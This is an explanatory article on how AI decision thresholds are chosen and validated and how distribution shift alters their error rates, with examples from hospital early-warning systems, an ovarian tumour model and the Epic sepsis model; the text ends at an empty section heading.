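# Distribution shift and the validation of AI decision thresholds in deployment

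## How a score becomes a decision and what validation establishes

In many AI systems, a model gives each case a score, and the system acts only if the score is at or above a decision threshold. Hospitals use such systems to call a doctor to a patient who may be getting worse. Courts consult risk scores for defendants, and companies that run chatbots use scores to block dangerous requests. Somebody chose each threshold using past data, called the source data, and checked how often it led to the wrong action. The system then runs in a target setting, which may be a different hospital or the same hospital two years later.

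Distribution shift is any difference between the source data and the target setting. The two may differ in the people they include, the machines used to measure them, or the share of people who have the disease. These differences can make a system miss more cases or raise more false alarms even when the model and the threshold stay the same. Developers check a system on past data, a step called validation, and how much protection this gives depends on what they measured and on whom.

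### From a score to a page on a doctor's phone

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an early-warning system that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in 2020 on its general internal medicine ward. Every hour, a script fetches each current patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. It cleans the data (the historical records included errors such as a body temperature of 6,932 °C) and computes a score for each patient's risk of deterioration. Two cut points divide the scores into low, medium and high risk. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the system pages the ward doctors and the charge nurse with a link to a clinical protocol, under which nurses take vital signs every four hours. The system does not page them about that patient again for 48 hours.

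The developers set the high-risk threshold after consulting the clinicians who would carry the phones. The clinicians wanted few false alerts and recommended about two for each true one. The developers tried a range of thresholds on past admissions and looked for the one at which 40% of flagged stays ended in death, intensive care, a move to the ward's higher-acuity beds, or palliative care. That is 1.5 false alerts for each true one, slightly stricter than the clinicians had recommended.

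### Counting right and wrong decisions

The 40% is a positive predictive value, one of several measures that all come from the same four counts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, worked through them for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and a common recommendation is to choose the advanced one at a probability of 10% or more. In 894 women, that threshold gave these counts:

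| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10% or higher | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Score below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the threshold flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Together, sensitivity and the false-positive rate make up the operating point. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor who receives an alert needs the PPV because she does not yet know whether her patient is a true case. The PPV depends on prevalence, the share of true cases in the population, which was 49% among these women and is far lower on an ordinary ward.

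All of these figures change when the threshold moves, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because it measures only how well the model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. For ADNEX it was 0.91, where 0.5 would mean chance and 1 a perfect ranking. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Van Calster and colleagues pointed out how little the AUROC shows about decisions. For example, if every ADNEX score were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

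Calibration covers what ranking leaves out, namely whether the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The simplest test is average agreement. Add up the predicted probabilities to get the expected number of cases, and divide the observed number by it. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, so these women had 23% more cancers than the scores implied. The calibration slope tests whether the scores are spread too widely or too narrowly. To get it, statisticians fit the line

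log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score

and b is the slope. A value below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, with high ones overstating the risk and low ones understating it; a value above 1 means that they are too timid. The slope for ADNEX was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread was about right and the whole scale sat too low. With b held at 1, the same fit gave a = 0.81. On that estimate a woman with a score of 10% had a real risk of about 20%, and a surgeon who believed she was operating at a 10% risk was in fact waiting for twice that.

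### Rules for choosing a threshold

A team can fix a target sensitivity and lower the threshold until the model catches, say, 90% of past cases. This rule is appealing when missed cases are the main danger. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* (Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule, based on a statistic that weights sensitivity above PPV, to replace the default cutoff of 0.5 in a classifier of blood-cell images. Missed infected cells fell from 177 to 61 out of 2,067. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed sensitivity targets because they ignore the false positives incurred in reaching them. Depending on the prevalence and the false-positive rate, 90% sensitivity can require very different thresholds, and some may produce too many false positives to justify the extra cases caught.

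A false-positive budget is the largest share of non-cases a team is willing to flag, perhaps 5%. The team needs only the scores of non-cases to find the cutoff.

Youden's index does without a target. It is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, and the rule picks the threshold at which this difference is largest. The neutrality is only apparent. Write π for the prevalence, C_FN for the cost of a missed case and C_FP for the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per person is

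π × C_FN × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × C_FP × false-positive rate

and the threshold that maximises Youden's index also minimises this cost when π × C_FN equals (1 − π) × C_FP. So the rule quietly assumes that a missed case is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, drew the awkward consequence: carry the threshold to a population with a different prevalence, and it is optimal for a different set of costs, although nobody's preferences have changed.

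Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, tested several rules for choosing a cutoff on a deterioration score that runs from 0 to 100, using data from 48,790 admissions to a Korean hospital. Only about one score reading in 413 came before an event, so Youden's index treated a missed event reading as about 410 times as bad as a false alarm. They compared it with a target of 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, which earlier studies had found manageable for staff, and with the F1 score, which averages PPV and sensitivity.

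| Rule | Cutoff | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 16% | 1.2% | 19.2 |
| Alert budget | 29 | 59% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 6.4 |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 0.3% | 13.6% | 0.7 |

All three rows use the same model. The PPVs are far below CHARTwatch's 40%, partly because Jang and colleagues counted single readings while the Toronto team counted whole hospital stays. A PPV means little unless the unit is known. Several of the Korean researchers work for the company behind the score, which is a reason to be careful with the study's comparisons against rival scores but hardly affects this one. The budget also did not determine a single cutoff, since any value from 23 to 39 met it, with sensitivity falling from 67% to 44% as the cutoff rose.

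An alert budget makes the threshold depend on the whole mix of people the system scores. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a warning system that allowed alarms before 10% of treatments for each symptom, which set the nausea threshold at a predicted risk of 22.9%. The nausea alarms had a PPV of 28.5% and caught about a third of the coming cases. Across nine symptoms, the separate 10% budgets together produced an alarm before 36% of treatments.

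### The cost rule and net benefit

If the scores are probabilities, the costs alone determine the threshold. Suppose that a patient has the disease with probability p. Acting is a mistake if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake if she is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the cost rule:

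t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for ADNEX from rough percentages of patients who die or suffer severe harm. It uses 5% for an unnecessary operation, 95% for an undetected cancer and 15% for a detected cancer, since treatment does not save everyone. Missing a cancer therefore adds 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points of harm, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 6%. In the paper's data, the threshold with the fewest errors of both kinds was 31%, which would have missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 2% at the 6% threshold.

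People disagree about how to weigh such harms. In discussions reported by Van Calster and colleagues, clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX. Habit also influences the choice of threshold. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes how guidelines favour memorable values, which can leave patients just short of a round number without treatment that would have lowered their risk.

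The derivation takes p to be a real probability, and that is the rule's weak spot. The team behind one emergency-department sepsis alert set its threshold at 0.05 and conceded in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* that, because models of its type calibrate badly, nobody should read the number as a 5% risk. ADNEX shows the size of the problem in a much better model. At a cost ratio of nine to one the rule prescribes 10%, but when Van Calster and colleagues searched for the threshold with the lowest cost in their 894 women, they found it at 6%, because the scores ran low. (The match with the other 6% is a coincidence.)

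Net benefit puts the same reasoning into a measure of performance. It credits the model with its true positives and charges it for its false positives, at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and N is the number of people. For ADNEX at 10% this is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44. The usual comparisons are treating nobody, which scores zero, and treating everybody. Giving all 894 women the advanced operation would have scored 0.43. Compared with that, using the model spared 296 women an unnecessary operation but missed 20 cancers. If avoiding nine unnecessary operations is worth treating one cancer, the 296 are worth about 33 treated cancers, which leaves a net benefit equivalent to treating 13 more cancers.

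Because clinicians differ over the threshold t, researchers plot net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds in a decision curve. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. A model that is badly calibrated around the threshold in use can have a lower net benefit than those strategies, and patients would then do better if the hospital stopped using it.

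### A threshold is an estimate

Whatever rule the team uses, it sets the threshold from a finite sample, and a different sample would have produced a different threshold. For a false-positive budget, the team can calculate the size of this effect exactly.

Suppose that a team wants a false-positive rate of 5% and has scores from 200 people without the disease. It sorts the scores, takes the 191st smallest as the cutoff and flags anyone who scores higher. The 200 scores cut the number line into 201 gaps, and a new person without the disease is equally likely to land in any of them. Ten gaps lie above the cutoff, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/201, just under 5%. (The 190th score would leave eleven gaps, and 5.5%.)

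That figure is an average over all the samples of 200 that the team might have drawn, and the rate from its one sample can differ. The size of the variation can be calculated by replacing each score with its percentile among all people without the disease. These percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 regardless of how the scores were distributed, and the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The cutoff is the 191st smallest of 200 scores, so its percentile follows Beta(191, 10), and the share of people above it, which is the actual false-positive rate, follows Beta(10, 191). This distribution has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The rate will fall between about 2.7% and 7.7% for 90% of samples, which is 27 to 77 false alerts per 1,000 healthy patients. This variation occurs even when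 the team carries out the procedure correctly and there is no distribution shift.

The result is standard in conformal prediction, a family of methods that set cutoffs from ranked scores. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the field's usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, and that the tail determines how often a team gets an unlucky sample. The spread shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, according to the variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), so using 2,000 negative cases instead of 200 would reduce the standard deviation to about half a point.

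Sampling error affects sensitivity targets more, because true cases are usually scarcer than non-cases. With 50 cases and a target of 90%, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The calculation also assumes independent scores, which hospital data often violate. For example, 200 readings from 40 patients carry less information than 200 readings from 200 patients.

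A threshold chosen to maximise a statistic such as Youden's index is fitted partly to chance features of the sample. Wynants and colleagues warn that accuracy is then often lower in new data, especially if the threshold was chosen using a small dataset. The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of data and test it once on another, as Dehbi and colleagues did with blood cell data.

### What each kind of validation can establish

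Internal validation tests a model on data from the same population as the training data, by holding some cases back or by resampling. It can show that the model learned patterns that hold beyond its training cases, and it gives fair error rates for other people from that population. Both results require a clean split between training and test cases. The malaria images carried no patient identifiers, so cells from one patient may be in both sets, and Dehbi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results too favourable. Half of their test images showed infected cells, so a clinic would also have to recalculate the PPV for its own patients.

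In temporal validation, the test cases come from a later period at the same place. This tests the model against whatever changed in between and matches real use, where patients always arrive after training has ended. External validation tests the fixed model in another place or population. Van Calster and colleagues use "external" for both, though a model can pass one and fail the other. The ADNEX figures come from an external validation in this broader sense. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women joined a later study between 2015 and 2019. The model's ranking held up well but its calibration did not, a problem the AUROC alone would not have shown.

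All three normally use stored records that somebody has already assembled and cleaned. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output. CHARTwatch's silent trial began in November 2019, and most of the problems it revealed would not have appeared in a stored dataset. The hospital was switching to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and the developers had to rescale the new values before the model could use them. Connections to the databases of medications and nurses' notes proved unreliable, so the developers dropped both sources, with no loss of performance. When the pandemic arrived, the hospital moved patients between wards and formed new care teams, and the developers had to make sure that the system still followed the right patients and paged the right doctors. They extended the trial from four months to ten. Pou-Prom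 and colleagues note that there is no accepted method for deciding how long a silent trial should last.

A silent trial also gives error rates for current patients before any alert has influenced their care. On admissions from January to May 2020, the PPV was 30.6% at the threshold the team had chosen to give 40%. In live use, from August 2020 to March 2022, it was 27.2%, or about 2.7 false alerts for each true one. Over the same two periods the AUROC for that outcome rose from 0.735 to 0.768, so monitoring only how well the system ranked patients would have suggested that it was improving. The published account does not explain the shortfall. Some of it may be due to chance in the original sample, and some to patients with very short or very long stays, whom the developers excluded when they chose the threshold but included in the test. The pandemic is another obvious possibility. In the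 live period, doctors were also acting on the alerts, and good care prevents some of the outcomes that would have made an alert count as true.

None of these studies can show that patients fare better, because that requires comparing care with and without the system. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep good discrimination and calibration after deployment while the decisions it prompts harm patients. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which tests a predictor of death in neurocritical care, illustrates this danger. At the model's external operating point, nearly 70% of the patients it flagged as high risk went home alive, and the paper warns against using the threshold to limit treatment.

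Sensitivity is the share of cases whose scores reach t, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases whose scores do. A validation study estimates those shares for the people it sampled, under the equipment and practices of that place and time, so a validated operating point describes only that distribution. The same threshold may produce different numbers elsewhere. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports decision curves for a single type of sepsis model in two intensive-care databases, with a modest net benefit at low thresholds in one and limited benefit in the other. A larger validation sample from one setting narrows the error bars for that setting only. The Beta(10, 191) calculation allows for uncertainty, but it too holds only while new patients come from the same distribution as the original 200.

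## How each kind of shift changes the error rates at a fixed threshold

New patients can differ from the original ones in several ways, and each way affects a fixed threshold differently. To tell them apart, let X stand for the inputs that a model receives about a person and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a case and Y = 0 for a non-case. Their joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

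P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is how common each set of inputs is, and P(Y | X) is the risk for a person with those inputs. P(Y) is the prevalence, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases and among non-cases. Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift each change one of these factors. The scores can also shift because X is measured differently, while the people stay the same.

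A made-up blood test can show all four. It gives each person a single score, which is the model's only input. The scores of non-cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of cases follow one with mean 2 and the same spread. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 64%, and the AUROC is 0.92. If the prevalence is 5%, then among 1,000 people the test flags 32 of the 50 cases and about 47 of the 950 non-cases, so the PPV is 40%. With π for the prevalence and s for the score, Bayes' theorem gives each person's risk:

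log-odds of being a case = log(π/(1 − π)) + 2s − 2

A person exactly at the threshold has a risk of 16%.

### Label shift and the prior correction

In label shift the prevalence changes, but cases still look like cases and non-cases like non-cases:

P_target(Y) ≠ P_source(Y), while P_target(X | Y) = P_source(X | Y)

A larger share of people with a cough have flu in January than in June, though a typical flu patient may look the same in both months. Sensitivity depends only on the cases and the false-positive rate only on the non-cases, so neither changes when only the prevalence changes. The AUROC also stays the same, but PPV and calibration change. If the prevalence in the blood-test example falls from 5% to 1%, the test flags about 6 of the 10 cases in every 1,000 people and about 50 non-cases. The PPV drops from 40% to 11%, and the risk at the threshold drops from 16% to 3.5%.

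Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out a correction for predicted probabilities in this situation. A person's odds of having the disease equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common her inputs are among cases than among non-cases. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so the correction only has to replace the old prevalence odds with the new ones:

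new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

If the prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, its odds fall from 0.111 to 0.0204, a ratio of 0.184. A predicted probability of 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives corrected odds of 0.184, or a probability of about 15.5%.

Saerens and colleagues tried this on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up only 10%. Given the true prevalence, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 40% it made almost no difference. The experiment was a favourable one, because they built each test set by deciding how many examples to take from each class, which makes label shift the only change. (Their paper is better known for a way to estimate the new prevalence when nobody knows it.)

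The correction does not change the ranking of patients, but it can change who gets an alert. At 1% prevalence, a clinic that acts at a 16% risk would have to raise its blood-test threshold to 2.47. Its PPV would be 32% and its false-positive rate 0.7%, but it would catch only 32% of cases instead of 64%. The higher threshold is right if the harms of the two errors are the same as before, but a clinic that had promised to catch a fixed share of cases could not accept it.

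### Covariate shift

In covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, but the risk for each input stays the same:

P_target(X) ≠ P_source(X), while P_target(Y | X) = P_source(Y | X)

A bank that opens a branch near a university will see more young applicants. If a 20-year-old with a given income and debt is as likely to default as before, the bank faces a covariate shift.

In the blood test example, a specialist clinic might see only people who score above 1 because family doctors send everyone else home. The threshold of 1.645 still flags the same people, so the PPV stays at 40%. This happens only because the referral rule removes nobody above the threshold. Low-scoring cases and non-cases never reach the clinic, so sensitivity rises to 76% and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 32%. The AUROC falls to 0.80 because the remaining people are more alike. In general, a covariate shift can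 change all four of these measures.

Covariate shift can change a model's error rates at a fixed threshold without changing its calibration. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a model with the right risk for every input stays perfectly calibrated under covariate shift, provided that the new setting contains no inputs absent from the old one. Real models overestimate the risk for some inputs and underestimate it for others, so their average calibration can change when the mix of inputs does.

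Prevalence in the specialist clinic is 22%, up from 5%, which an analyst could easily mistake for label shift. The prior correction would then multiply everyone's odds by 5.3, raising a correct risk of 16% at the threshold to 50%. A change in prevalence therefore does not by itself justify the correction.

Van Amsterdam predicts which kind of shift to expect by assuming that a new setting usually changes how common the causes are but not how they produce their effects. In prognosis, a model predicts a future outcome from present characteristics such as age, which are among its causes, so a new mix of patients is a covariate shift. Calibration should hold and the AUROC should change. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms and test results, so a new mix of patients is a label shift, and the AUROC should hold while calibration changes. If a model's AUROC and calibration both hold in a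 new hospital, the test was therefore weak, because the two hospitals were probably too similar.

To test the rule, van Amsterdam used 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models and compared each AUROC with the one in the original publication. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The data also had no usable calibration figures, so half of the prediction remains untested.

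### Concept shift

In concept shift the same inputs come to mean a different risk:

P_target(Y | X) ≠ P_source(Y | X)

After a town opens a bypass, eight o'clock on a Monday morning may no longer predict a traffic jam. This kind of shift can change any of the five measures, depending on whose risk changed and by how much.

Suppose a new treatment halves the risk at every score of the blood test. The scores don't change, so the test still flags 79 people in every 1,000, and monitoring the scores or the number of alerts would not reveal the shift. But only 20% of the people flagged now become cases, and predicted risks are twice the real ones. The false-positive rate rises to 6.5%, because some people with high scores who would once have fallen ill now stay well. Sensitivity stays at 64% because the treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, and the AUROC falls only from 0.92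 to 0.91.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the medical example of a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine. The model would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had been vaccinated. If vaccination status is not one of the model's inputs, the same inputs now correspond to a lower risk, which is concept shift. If it is an input, and the training data included enough vaccinated patients, only the proportion of vaccinated patients has changed, which is covariate shift.

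Researchers disagree about what the names of these shifts mean. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including one that requires the risk for a given input to change. They proposed a stricter scheme in which covariate shift can happen only when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift only when the outcome causes the inputs. In their scheme, concept shift changes the relationship between cause and effect while the distribution of the cause stays fixed. They considered the problem impossible to solve when both change at once.

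### A shift in the measurement

A new laboratory machine can change the recorded inputs while the patients stay the same. The model receives g(X) in place of X, where g is whatever the machine does to the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high is the household version. If the change adds a constant d to every score, then for cases and non-cases alike

P(s + d ≥ t | Y) = P(s ≥ t − d | Y)

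so a machine that reads high has the same effect as a lower threshold.

If every blood-test score rises by 0.5, the false-positive rate goes from 5% to 12.6% and sensitivity from 64% to 80%. At 5% prevalence, the PPV falls from 40% to 25%, and alerts rise from 79 to 160 per 1,000 people. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because everyone keeps their place in the ranking. But calibration gets worse, and a person who now scores 1.645 has a predicted risk of 16% and a real risk of 6.6%.

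A machine that reads low is more dangerous because a hospital that tracked only PPV would conclude that the system had improved. With every score down by 0.5, the PPV rises to 59% and doctors receive fewer false alarms, but the test catches only 44% of cases.

Scores can also rise because the patients are sicker. If a covariate shift moves both groups up by 0.5 and leaves the risk at each score unchanged, the prevalence is 12.5% and the threshold has the same operating point as with the faulty machine. However, its PPV is 48%, and the risk at the threshold is still 16%, so the extra alerts go to patients who need them.

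| Change | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC | Real risk at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% prevalence) | 5% | 64% | 40% | 0.92 | 16% |
| Label shift to 1% prevalence | 5% | 64% | 11% | 0.92 | 3.5% |
| Covariate shift, only scores above 1 | 32% | 76% | 40% | 0.80 | 16% |
| Covariate shift, sicker patients | 12.6% | 80% | 48% | 0.92 | 16% |
| Concept shift, risk halved | 6.5% | 64% | 20% | 0.91 | 8% |
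| Measurement shift, scores up by 0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 25% | 0.92 | 6.6% |

### Why the AUROC can hide a failed threshold

Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would still be 0.92 if the faulty machine added 5 to every score and the test flagged almost everyone. If a hospital replaces half of its machines and the new ones read 0.5 too high, patients tested on different machines are ranked slightly out of order, and the AUROC for the whole hospital falls from 0.921 to 0.915. A sample of ordinary size could not distinguish that drop from chance, yet the false-positive rate for patients on the new machines is two and a half times the old one.

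The AUROC can also fall when the model does not need retraining. In the specialist clinic, it drops from 0.92 to 0.80 even though the threshold flags the same people and each of them has the same risk as before. To check whether a threshold still works, a hospital needs the sensitivity, false-positive rate and PPV at that threshold, and the calibration near it.

Calibration is also limited because it often cannot identify why the scores are wrong. The drop in prevalence and the faulty machine both add a constant to the error in the log-odds, which changes the intercept a of the calibration fit and leaves the slope b at 1. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, showed roughly this pattern with scores that were too low, but the cause cannot be determined from the pattern alone. The false-positive rate helps to separate the two explanations because it changes with the faulty machine but not with prevalence.

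### Whether sensitivity and specificity depend on prevalence

Doctors often learn that PPV depends on prevalence while sensitivity and specificity do not. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", though it adds that study design and population can make them vary in practice. The claim about prevalence is arithmetically correct. If a clinic's number of cases doubled and the new cases resembled the old ones, sensitivity would stay the same.

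When prevalence changes, the mix of cases usually changes too. A hospital has a higher prevalence of most diseases than a family practice because its patients have more advanced illness and because doctors have already sent the clearly healthy people home. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how this alters test performance, using a pregnancy test as an example. At an antenatal clinic, nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is, so the test will look better there than among women in the first days of a pregnancy.

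A simulation of this effect used a disease defined by a continuous quantity, such as a true fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more, and a test that measures it with some error. The error matters mainly for people near the cutoff. As the average glucose fell, so did the prevalence, and more of the remaining cases lay just above 7.0, where the test could miss them. More of the non-cases lay well below it. Sensitivity therefore fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30% over the range simulated. Populations with the same prevalence could also differ in sensitivity. At a prevalence of 20%, it was 85% in this population and 98% in one where most people were clearly ill or clearly well.

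Real studies show the effect less consistently. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. If that held over a wide range, specificity would be 2 to 10 points lower in a clinic where prevalence was 20 points higher than in the study population. A 10-point drop would mean 10 more false alarms for every 100 patients without the condition. Prevalence stands in here for differences between patients that the studies did not fully record.

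Milder cases can lower a test's sensitivity. Suppose that half of the cases in a screening programme using the blood test are at an early stage, with scores averaging 1 instead of 2. Sensitivity at the same threshold falls from 64% to 45%, and the AUROC falls to 0.84. At a prevalence of 1%, the PPV is 8%, whereas a calculation that adjusted only for prevalence would have predicted 11%. The false-positive rate rises when non-cases are harder to tell from cases. If a fifth of the people without the disease have a similar illness and their scores also average 1, it rises from 5% to 9%.

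Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical case with a larger gap. A family doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, based on a study that compared patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients at an orthopaedic clinic. About 10% of his patients with respiratory symptoms have such an infection, so he calculates a PPV of 78%. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With those figures and the same, correct prevalence of 10%, the PPV is 50%.

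Pure label shift is therefore rare outside datasets assembled by label. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many people with and without a disease to include, and the prior correction can undo that choice exactly if they sampled each group fairly. Van Amsterdam concedes that changes confined to the outcome may be unrealistic, partly because many diagnostic models include inputs, such as age, that help to cause the disease. Outside medicine, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an email filter that receives a different form of spam from the one it was trained on. The filter's sensitivity could fall sharply even if the share of spam stayed the same.

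### Where shifts come from in a hospital

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, group the causes of shift by what changed in the hospital: its technology, its patients and setting, or people's behaviour. These groups do not match the factors in the formulas. One event often changes several factors at once, so a hospital that knows the cause of a shift may still have to measure its effect on the error rates.

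A change in how health records are coded or stored can shift a model's inputs even when patients' health stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* examines claims from more than 18 million American adults as insurers moved from ICD-9 to the next edition of the international disease codes. One in six diagnostic categories changed in prevalence by more than 20% at once. This can have the same effect on a model's inputs as a real rise in disease. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care lost accuracy when the hospital switched record software, because the new software stored the same measurements differently. Changing how the model received its data allowed it to work with both products.

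Older troponin tests were positive almost only in patients with heart attacks, but the newer high-sensitivity tests can be positive in several other conditions. If a rule treats any detectable troponin as a warning, switching to the newer tests raises the scores of some non-cases more than those of cases. This is worse than adding a constant to every score, because it can make the ranking less accurate as well as the threshold less suitable.

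A change in the patient population can combine a covariate shift with a change in the risk for a given set of inputs. An urban hospital that buys rural practices, for instance, will see a different mix of ages and illnesses, and the rural patients may also have a different risk for the same inputs if they have conditions or habits that the model does not record. One algorithm for predicting outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. A drop of that size could come from a narrower range of patients, as in the specialist clinic, or from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and the two AUROCs are not enough to tell which.

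Shifts caused by changes in behaviour are the hardest to anticipate, because the cause may have nothing to do with the disease. After a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms get tested, which changes both the prevalence and the spectrum of disease among those tested. When the United States introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among those patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to record milder cases, so correcting for prevalence alone would have been wrong.

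A change as small as a pen mark can alter a classifier's error rates. When researchers tested a commercial melanoma classifier on the same skin lesions before and after marking them with a surgical marker, its specificity differed by up to 40%. Prevalence and severity cannot explain the difference, because the lesions were the same. A dermatology clinic that marks suspicious moles before photographing them could have a very different false-positive rate from a family practice that does not, even if their patients were identical.

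## Sepsis alerts carried from hospital to hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment lowers the risk of death, but in the first hours doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis. Many hospitals therefore run a model that alerts staff to likely cases. The most common one in the United States is probably the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' health-record software.

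Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built it from the records of three health systems and suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Many chose a threshold of 5 or 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, which is mainly about the jump in alerts when the pandemic began.

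### A threshold of 6 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a threshold of 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33%, a PPV of 12% and a false-positive rate of 17%. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Doctors were already treating most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time.

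As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a threshold of 6 was low. The company said that it would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for attending doctors and nurses. Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the study lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals need to do before deployment.

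The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis followed two bell curves of equal width, as in the blood test example, then at that AUROC a threshold that lowered the false-positive rate to 5% would catch 12% of cases and raise the PPV only to about 15%. Tuning the model's weights could have improved the ranking, but the weights of version 1 were fixed.

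### Predicting sepsis or predicting its treatment

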